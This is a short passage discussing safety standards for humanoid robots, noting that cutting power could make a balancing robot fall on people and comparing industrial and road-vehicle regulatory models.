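In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards suit static, isolated machines and overlook untrained users and robots that must keep their balance. ISO's proposal for the self-balancing standard makes a similar point about mobility. Cutting the power is a good emergency response for an arm bolted to the floor, but it could make a humanoid fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

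The industrial model seems better for a robot's body, because physical limits can work even when perception fails. Road vehicles are a better guide to software that runs on thousands of machines, because one error can recur in all of them and a regulator may need pooled reports to find it. Makers could also first put their robots in workplaces closed to the public and collect data on injuries and operating hours. But only trained adults would be around those robots, so a good record there would be weak evidence of safety in homes with toddlers and pets.
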